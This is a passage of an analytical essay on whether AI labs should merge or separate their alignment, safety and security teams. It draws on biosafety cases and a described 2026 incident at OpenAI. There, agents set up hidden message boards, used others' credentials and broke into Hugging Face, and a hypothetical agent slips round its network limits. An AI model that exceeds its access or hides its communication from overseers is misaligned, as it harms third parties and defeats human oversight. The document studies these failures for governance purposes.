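OpenAI had therefore divided the work mainly by how advanced the models were, rather than by whether harm would come from accidents or misuse. The Preparedness team dealt with both, assessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether it could act dangerously by itself. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, told the US Senate that OpenAI was using it to drive the company's work on catastrophic risk. He also described "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing successively more powerful systems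 and learning from the problems that appear.

*OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology news site The Next Web, lists three teams that OpenAI closed before the summer of 2026. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. It closed AGI Readiness that October, when its leader resigned, and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

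The loss of Superalignment probably mattered most. As Lawfare recounts, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike wrote after resigning that it had been "struggling for compute". According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so TNW's description of it as the successor to Superalignment is misleading. When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, its seven employees moved to other teams.

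Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, testified in Elon Musk's court case against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports him saying that other teams had taken over some of the research of two closed teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He listed groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. He did not list the security team, which suggests that OpenAI treats protecting its own systems as a separate job from making its models safe.

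### Safety under a vice president of research

The July change brought alignment and safety closer together. Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Zeff's account of the memo does not mention the security team.

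A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

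Both sides agree that different senior people now lead the work on different subjects, but it is unclear how close those people are to the teams building the product. TNW's original article placed them inside those teams. OpenAI says they report to Jain, which would give them some distance from the product managers, though Jain's own manager has a role in research.

Dividing the work by subject can also leave gaps. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with strong hacking skills ignored the limits of their task. A cybersecurity lead would naturally assess the skills, but none of the three subjects OpenAI named clearly covers the willingness to ignore limits. The alignment team presumably studies that willingness, so OpenAI still needs someone to consider it together with the skills.

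Preparedness had also lacked stable leadership. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in 2024 and was advertising the post in December 2025, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but about five months later he moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. Other safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Heidecke, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams among them. A new head needs time to learn which warnings deserve attention and which managers will listen to them, so the turnover may have weakened the team as much as the reorganization did.

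Even after these changes, OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "Critical" level. This is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI had stopped taking severe risks seriously. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so the slowdown provides little evidence about which arrangement of teams works better.

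### Integration or independence

Chen's argument for integration, according to the memo, was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to WIRED, Chen said safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that more capable technology required stronger safeguards. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

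A safety team can do more if it is involved early. The advisers who first saw the bird flu experiments as finished manuscripts could only recommend how much to publish. Similarly, a safety team that first sees a model when it is finished can delay its release or add filters, but changing the training by then is expensive. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, because the people who write the assessments don't work closely with the models.

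Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities. Fortune (2024) quotes Leike's resignation post, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" after long disagreements with the company's leaders. Leike repeated the criticism to the Financial Times in 2026, after joining Anthropic, a competitor. Other critics, whom TNW does not name, argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

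Superalignment's history complicates this argument. The team had its own name and leaders and a public promise of resources, but it ran short of computing power because it depended on the company's leadership for it. The FDA's laboratory safety office had a similar problem when it had to negotiate for money with the centres it oversaw. Moving a safety team out of research would do little good if the research side still controlled the resources the team needed for its tests.

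David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, thought the company's problems went deeper than its rules. He had led the drafting of its current policy on severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, moving the safety teams again won't fix much unless someone is also willing to wait for evidence before a launch.

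Some critics want enforcement moved outside the company altogether. Palmer, Potter and colleagues, in *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, compare the present arrangement to letting drug companies approve their own drugs. They describe a filter between users and a model. One layer checks each request against lists of controlled microbes, materials and techniques. Another checks the answer and removes prohibited instructions. They argue that a regulator or another independent body could run the filter because it works without access to the model's weights.

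Their design suggests that an outside body could enforce misuse rules, but it does not show that one would do it better. The design would also have been little help in July, when OpenAI deliberately ran the agents without its misuse filters and they attacked through network connections. An outside filter works only if the lab must send the model's traffic through it, including during internal tests.

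Chen and Leike disagree mainly about the relation between safety and research. Brockman mentioned security, but very little of the dispute is about whether safety and security staff should work together, and merging those teams at OpenAI would not resolve their disagreement. OpenAI could satisfy much of what both want by having safety researchers work alongside the people training a model, while an executive with no responsibility for research decides whether the model is safe to release.

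### Who approves a release

OpenAI has a body that spans its teams, the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the group works as follows:

1. Staff test a new model's abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and send the group a report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. It covers malicious users, a model that causes harm on its own, and security.
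4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The reports combine much of what separate alignment, safety and security teams know. Safeguards against a malicious user might include refusals, monitoring and restricted access, while those against a misaligned model might include evidence that it follows instructions and a design that denies it the means to do damage. A reviewer who sees both lists can notice, for instance, that a model safe enough for public use would be dangerous in an internal test with its filters off.

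The Safety Advisory Group is less independent, because it advises people who want the product to succeed. Under the framework, it should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

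Anthropic gives a larger role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, this officer approves decisions on training and release, handles reports of violations and tells the board about serious ones. The chief executive and the officer jointly decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Before release, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

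The officer has real authority but little independence from research. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models, but a chief science officer who approves releases also has a stake in them. The policy lets staff report violations to the officer anonymously, but this is less reassuring if the violation involves research the officer leads.

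The same policy linked misuse prevention and security by requiring both stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger protection of the weights for a model that crossed a threshold. Anthropic has separate groups for alignment research, misuse safeguards and security, but the policy does not specify who the head of each group reports to.

Google DeepMind relies on councils to approve its plans for dealing with a dangerous model. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and lists three councils as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, leads its AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chairs its Responsibility and Safety Council. The third council belongs to Google, the parent company. The framework does not specify which council prevails if they disagree.

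Google DeepMind has also put alignment and risk assessment closer together than OpenAI did in 2023. In a 2024 summary of their work, its researchers described a single team that did alignment research and tested models for dangerous capabilities. That team belonged to a larger organization that also trained Google's Gemini models to behave safely. The company's safety framework also covers the security of model weights, but does not name the people responsible for it.

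| | Alignment and misuse work | Security reporting line | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Both under the vice president of research and safety | Not public | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| **Anthropic** | Separate teams, reporting lines not set out in its policy | Not set out in its policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Google DeepMind** | Closely linked teams in one organization | Not set out in its framework | One or more councils |

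Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both issued newer versions of these policies, so some details in the table may be out of date. But in all three companies, people with senior research or business roles have had a large part in the final decision. This resembles the CDC's oversight of its own laboratories, except that the AI labs' arrangements are mostly voluntary.

### The board committee and the embedded assessors

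OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is further removed from research. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. According to the Foundation, the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) states that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI testing for the US government, is joining Kolter on the committee.

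The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so the committee is independent of the research managers but not of the company's financial success. The committee's power depends partly on whether it has staff to investigate for it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an AI policy nonprofit and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without staff, it would have to rely on reports from the managers it oversees, much as senior Army officials relied on what Dugway's leaders chose to tell them.

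Outside assessors can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI has let other organizations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of its external testing. Such tests show what a model can do but not necessarily how the company responds to a warning. The evaluator METR went further for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies gave it access to their best internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies decided which private information METR could publish.

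That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

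An embedded assessor could notice problems that an outside test would miss. An assessor reading OpenAI's incident records in July might have connected the message board seen in May with the security incident that responders opened on 5 July, but only with permission to read both alignment and security records. The scope of access therefore matters more here than the number of assessors.

Bank examiners have more power than these assessors because they work for a government agency that can punish the bank, whereas the assessors are there by agreement. The assessors can publicly criticize a decision to continue a test or release a model, but the company still makes that decision. Voluntary access can also lapse, as it did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute beforehand.

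### What the EU code and California's law require

The European Union and California both expect labs to manage safety and security in one framework. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models requires a "Safety and Security Framework", with measures to prevent dangerous behaviour and misuse and to protect model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that covers how they assess dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased weights and respond to serious incidents.

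OpenAI covers safety and security in one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It addresses hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, then security in a separate part. But OpenAI has two response plans, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents, and the framework does not explain which applies when a model causes a security breach, as happened in July. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour that may settle this.

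The EU code's reporting rules handle this overlap well. Companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. So a company doesn't have to decide whether an event was an alignment or security failure before reporting it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. That protection may matter if safety and security interests conflict. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret, but objected that the public could not judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information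 was involved. OpenAI's account does not show whether the information concerned a danger the law would have let them report.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires a lab to merge or separate its alignment, safety and security teams. SB 53 calls for internal governance practices that ensure a lab follows its own framework, but lets the lab design them.

The EU code is more specific about independence from research. It treats a company as meeting its standard on responsibilities if, among other things, the executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks they create, and at least one executive with no responsibility for either area monitors how the company manages those risks. A board committee or similar body oversees the whole process.

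This standard is compatible with much of what both sides at OpenAI argue. Chen and Brockman can keep safety staff close to the researchers, because the code makes the heads of research responsible for risk. But a vice president of both research and safety is a poor fit for the monitoring role, so OpenAI would need to give that role to another senior executive or show in a different way that it meets the standard.

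## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI labs

Merging safety and security staff might have helped in four of the ten cases below. In all four, a smaller change could probably have helped as much.

| Case | Division | What failed | Did separation or lack of independence contribute? | Would a merger have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fort Detrick, 2001–2002** | Safety inquiry, security reviews and FBI investigation | Nobody connected Ivins's secret swabbing with his access to the strain in the letters | Separation, after the attacks | Perhaps in identifying him sooner, but not in preventing the letters |
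| **Bird flu experiments, 2011** | Containment review before the work, misuse review after it | Nobody had to ask whether anyone should make the viruses | Separation a little, the missing duty much more | Only if the merged committee had that duty |
| **CDC anthrax, 2014** | Two laboratories using one method | Nobody checked that the method killed spores | Neither, mainly | No |
| **CDC bird flu, 2014** | Risk of infection and permission to hold the virus | A team leader told no superior for a month | Separation | Yes, but so would a joint checklist |
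| **NIH smallpox, 2014** | Two agencies sharing a cold room | Nobody was responsible for everything in it | Neither, mainly | No |
| **Dugway, 2015** | Strict rules for live anthrax, none for dead | Staff trusted weak tests, and managers played down mishaps | Mainly lack of independence | Very little |
| **Winnipeg, 2019** | Personnel investigation and export approval | The laboratory shipped viruses for a scientist under investigation | Separation, inside a joint system | Perhaps, but so would a security sign-off on exports |
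| **Boston University, 2022** | University reviewers and federal funder | The funder learned of the experiments from the news | Neither, mainly, because the rules left a gap | No |
| **OpenAI, 2026** | Staff who had seen the agents' messages and leaders of the July response | Staff let one test continue and restarted others too soon | Separation partly, independence unknown | Probably in early July, less so in June |
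| **UK institute, 2026** | Developer and tester | The tester relied on the developer's training of the model | Separation, but for the sake of independence | No, because the tester would lose its independence |

### Missing facts and missing authority

In the four cases where a merger looks useful, somebody made a decision without a fact that another person or office already had. A short phone call could have conveyed each fact. People in a merged team are more likely to make that call, but they can still fail to. At OpenAI, for example, staff found the message board on 27 June, but leaders still had not heard of it on 5 July, even though both groups were responding to security alerts.

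Some organizations that had already joined safety and security still had problems. The University of Wisconsin's joint task force did not prevent the dispute over the ferret experiments, and Canada's joint law did not stop the Winnipeg shipment. The Army's biosurety programme joined the two after the anthrax letters. Yet Ivins kept his security clearance until 10 July 2008, when the FBI already suspected him, according to a Washington Post report cited in FAS's *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008). The revised regulation that the Army issued that month listed "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness" among the traits that could disqualify someone. A supervisor could have used that list to disqualify Ivins, but also many harmless scientists.

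The Defense Department's response to Dugway shows that an organization can combine safety and security without making its checks independent. In 2016 the department set up an office to help oversee a joint biosafety and biosecurity programme. That year the Army moved Dugway's biological testing operation to Edgewood, a centre in Maryland that also did research and development. GAO found in 2018 that the agreement between the two sites did not distinguish testing from research or include guidelines on conflicts of interest. By then the department had carried out 18 of the 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation, but it had no way of measuring whether they worked.

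The select agent programme, by contrast, became somewhat more independent without merging or splitting anything. In December 2017 it adopted a procedure under which the CDC and the agriculture department lead inspections of each other's laboratories. GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations from that year as implemented. The procedure is an improvement, though agencies that inspect each other have a reason to be lenient.

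Outside reviewers also need some control over what they review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the warnings of May and June, where independent scrutiny of the staff's decisions would have been most useful.

A merger can also do harm if managers use it to save money. The U.S. Army investigation found that staff cuts at Dugway had left people with extra duties and that managers had given quality control too few resources. Investigators did not treat this as the cause of the live shipments. But a lab that replaces two busy teams with one smaller team could easily create the same problem.

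A regulator's priorities also depend on what prompted its creation. GAO found that British and Canadian regulators concentrate on biological safety because accidents led to their oversight of laboratories. An AI lab that merges its safety and security teams after a hacking incident will probably prioritize security.

### An accident that behaves like an attack

It is harder to draw a line between accidents and attacks in an AI lab than in a biological one. Unlike anthrax spores in a tube, an AI agent may look for a way around whatever blocks its task, so it can act like an intruder even though nobody intended harm.

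For example, OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the software package service. In May they used those credentials to leave one another notes, without exploiting any vulnerability. A security log would have shown an authorized user on an approved service. By July, agents were using other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face. Since this was an attack to Hugging Face but an accident to OpenAI, WHO's definitions, which mostly sort biological incidents by intent, don't settle which team should handle the incident.

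One solution is to treat a misaligned model like an untrustworthy employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US government's definition of an insider threat covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Security staff therefore already deal with careless colleagues as well as spies, and could deal with a model without first deciding what it intended. But most insider-risk policies refer to people, so the paper recommends extending them to models in sensitive government work, with adversarial tests, continuous monitoring, and controls to limit the damage if these fail.

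They go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A lab can return a model to the moment before it misbehaved and rerun it many times, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5, whereas the Army could not do that with Ivins. Models are worse in another respect, because many copies can misbehave together, as they did at Hugging Face.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also uses the insider comparison. It argues that sorting threats by type misclassifies alignment failures, because they involve no outside adversary. It adds that no test before release can detect an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. That is true by definition, but labs should still monitor their tests, because the agents at OpenAI and the UK institute misbehaved during tests, when staff had the best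 chance of stopping them.

Separating accidents from misuse can also leave a gap in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. That safety case covers a model that schemes against the company and leaves misuse to a separate one. Comparing it with British guidance on human insiders showed that it omitted the possibility of a model helping a malicious person get into RobotCorp's systems. Biology has no close equivalent, because a microbe cannot knowingly help someone. Reviewers who read both safety cases together would be more likely to notice the omission.

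### Copying and speed

Microbes and model weights are both easy to copy, but a thief needs laboratory skills to grow and spread a microbe and mainly needs enough computers to use a model.

A model can also carry a habit from training into later work. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, agents set up a new message board. They ran on a model that had been in training while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Decontaminating a room removes the spores, but rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned, so a full repair needed alignment researchers as well as security engineers.

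AI incidents can move much faster than most laboratory accidents. On the morning of 10 July, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the other agents. About 30 hours later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A biosafety committee that meets once a month can adequately review an experiment that took a year to plan, but an AI lab also needs people who can act within minutes.

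### Manheim's objections

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and are increasingly well understood, while AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, economies and politics. Governments and scientists have spent decades reducing laboratory accidents and have banned biological weapons, but most ways of reducing AI risk are still theoretical. Biologists also have established safety standards and know which bodies to report to.

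One commenter on the essay pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood. But even if Manheim is right about what AI could attack, his point matters more for estimating the size of a catastrophe than for deciding whether two teams should share an incident log.

Manheim's point about standards is more relevant, though partly out of date. He wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents, and the EU code and California's law have since created some reporting duties. AI labs still have nothing like the American biosafety manual for running a dangerous test, though Dugway showed that biology's standards have had gaps too. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field needed. Sharing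 information about incidents ranked second for importance, and plans for responding to them ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but OpenAI's July response supports both priorities.

Manheim also observes that biologists generally accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally. An AI researcher whose agent escapes does not fall ill, so a lab can rely less on researchers' own caution when it decides who should be able to stop a test. Self-interest does not always make biologists careful either, since the CDC scientist rushed through the bird flu work to get to a meeting.

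Commercial pressure makes this worse. University scientists compete for grants and publications, but an AI company can lose customers and investors if a rival releases a better model first. Companies can still choose to wait. In late August, OpenAI was holding off on its largest planned training run of a certain kind while it checked its safeguards, and it acknowledged significant costs and delays. But this pause came after a public embarrassment, and stopping one test on 27 June would have caused far less expense and delay.

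Manheim says that similar strategies can sometimes be useful in both fields once people understand the limits of the comparison. He objects mainly to sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. A commenter called Steve replied that it makes no sense to ask whether an analogy is good in general, because the answer depends on what it is used for. His example was that he and Manheim are very similar in anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in films. Manheim accepted that a title such as "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy" might be better, but thought that in practice people were using the comparison carelessly.

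Steve's test is more useful here. The cases are good evidence about how warnings get lost between offices, because people in both fields write reports, answer to managers and dislike stopping their own work. However, the cases are a poor guide to containing a model that looks for weaknesses.

IAPS's *Catching bugs* also makes a specific comparison, drawing lessons for AI regulation from the select agent programme. It judges that the programme seems to have had a positive impact, partly because regulators have suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s. The suspensions suggest that inspectors found risky behaviour, but not that handling safety and security together helped them find it.

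### Different methods, shared response

The case for keeping safety and security specialists distinct is strong, because someone trained in one field won't necessarily be good at the other. Lin and colleagues describe a security problem as having three parts: something valuable, an adversary who wants it and a weakness the adversary can exploit. Safety problems are hard because of complexity and uncertainty. A security specialist therefore asks what a clever opponent would try next, while a safety specialist asks how the system might fail when nobody is trying to break it.

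*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument about laboratories where AI systems control robots. A mechanical cut-off that stops a robot arm from hitting someone cannot stop the system from giving out a dangerous protocol. Keeping the two kinds of control distinct prevents a laboratory from presenting its collision safeguards as a complete biosecurity policy. A merged AI team could make the same mistake by presenting a good misuse filter as protection against misaligned agents.

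But different methods do not require separate departments. Surgeons and anaesthetists have different training but work on the same patient. Lin and colleagues themselves call for joint risk management, integrated incident response and teams with several kinds of expertise. They warn that some training against attackers can make a model less accurate for ordinary users. Neither kind of specialist can weigh the added protection against the lost accuracy alone.

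Some measures also fall between the specialties. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A security team that looked only at network controls might have missed this simple precaution. Relying on it would also have been unwise, because a model that usually stays within its limits can still do serious damage when it doesn't.

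### The neglect of accidents

An organization can have two sets of specialists and still give one kind of harm most of its attention. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this has happened in policy on AI and biology, where policymakers have concentrated on people who might use AI to make a weapon and paid too little attention to people who might have an accident while using it.

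GovAI observes that accidents have occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI makes advanced biological work easier and draws more people into it, which may increase the number of accidents. It may also add "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of the usual rules. An AI lab's safety team that asks only whether a model could help a terrorist might overlook the risk of an accident by a hobbyist who gets excellent instructions from the model but has no safety cabinet.

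It proposes four priorities:

- AI companies would require proof of biosafety competence before giving users access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry would collect incidents and near misses in work that combines AI and biology, building on existing systems such as the select agent programme's.
- Insurers, funders and investors would consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to support.
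- Automated laboratories would have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must halt for review.

The proof of competence would probably help conscientious newcomers most, since they could train and qualify, but a careless user could switch to a model with public weights. The halting conditions transfer more easily to AI labs, because a lab can decide before a test begins which events will end it. Staff then don't have to decide whether to stop while they are hoping to see more of an interesting result.

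GovAI accepts that misuse, though rarer than accidents, is often more severe, and it treats biosafety as a foundation for targeted security measures. Its argument therefore does not mean that accidents deserve more attention than misuse. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts safeguards by whether they apply to deliberate misuse, legitimate research or both. An AI lab could sort its own safeguards in a similar way before deciding which staff to combine.

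### One warning sign, four designs

Suppose an AI lab is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent may use an internal service to download software but may not use the internet. It discovers that the service can also fetch web pages and starts using it to look for answers. An alignment researcher reading the agent's reasoning notices the plan. At about the same time, a security tool flags unusual traffic from the service but doesn't identify the agent. The table compares how four ways of organizing the staff might handle this.

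| Design | Who sees it | Who can stop the test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully separate teams** | Alignment sees the plan, security sees the traffic | The manager of the test, though security may be able to cut the connection | Security closes the route, alignment records another case of cheating, and the test resumes |
| **Separate teams with one incident channel** | Both teams, once either files a report | An on-call person named in the protocol | Nobody thinks the event worth reporting, or the channel carries too many false alarms |
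| **One department with specialist units** | Each unit sees its own clue, and the head should see both | The head of the department or a deputy | The head is unavailable, or softens the news for senior managers |
| **One merged team** | Whoever is on duty should see both clues | The duty officer or team leader | The person on duty knows one field well and misjudges the other |

If the teams are fully separate, the lab can miss the danger even when each team does its own job competently. The security engineer has no particular reason to expect the agent to look for another route. The alignment researcher has reason to expect this, but may not know how much of the company's network the agent could reach. The one advantage of separation is that two teams may notice something that one would overlook, but that only helps if one of them raises the alarm.

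With a single incident channel, staff don't have to classify an event before they report it. OpenAI acknowledged after July that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and its planned protocol resembles this design. The US agriculture department already has a similar arrangement for its laboratories. According to GAO, staff must report both infectious exposures and serious security breaches, such as theft, to senior officials, including the secretary of a joint committee, within two business days. An AI lab would need a much shorter deadline. Under the two-day rule, a report about the credentials that an agent found on Friday 10 July could have waited until Tuesday 14 July, after the agents had copied Hugging Face's code.

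The reporting channel is weakest at its first step, because the first person to see a problem may think it too routine to report. A list of problems that must be reported, like the one OpenAI is writing, should therefore include unapproved network routes. Someone also has to read the reports and connect them, or the lab will miss warnings that people did report.

In a department with specialist units, one executive is responsible for connecting clues from the different units and can settle disagreements between them, while the units keep their own methods and career paths. But all bad news passes through that executive. If the executive also runs research, or depends on the head of research for promotion, the design could work as badly as Dugway's management did. Specialists would need a way to report concerns to someone above the executive.

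In a merged team, the two clues are most likely to reach the same person quickly. A small lab may have little choice but to merge, since it might employ only three or four people for all this work. In a larger lab, the merged team's expertise could become lopsided, as it often has in biology. Pairing an alignment specialist with a security specialist on every shift would reduce this risk but would bring back part of the division.

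None of these designs determines who has the authority to stop the test. If the research manager must agree, the test could continue under any design. If any on-call specialist can stop it and only someone outside research can restart it, even fully separate teams could handle this warning fairly well, because either clue would be enough to stop the test. Stopping too often would waste staff time and computing power, but staff can usually rerun a software test, while a biologist who halts an animal experiment may lose months of work. AI labs can therefore reasonably stop on weaker evidence than biological laboratories can.

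Sharing would be more difficult if an employee had secretly instructed the agent to find the route, intending to steal model weights. A report sent to every alignment, safety and security specialist could warn that employee, who might be one of them. The security team would need to investigate while telling only a few people, and someone would still need to stop the test. In any of the designs, staff would need a confidential way to report a colleague, and whoever received the report would need the power to pause a test without explaining why to everyone involved.
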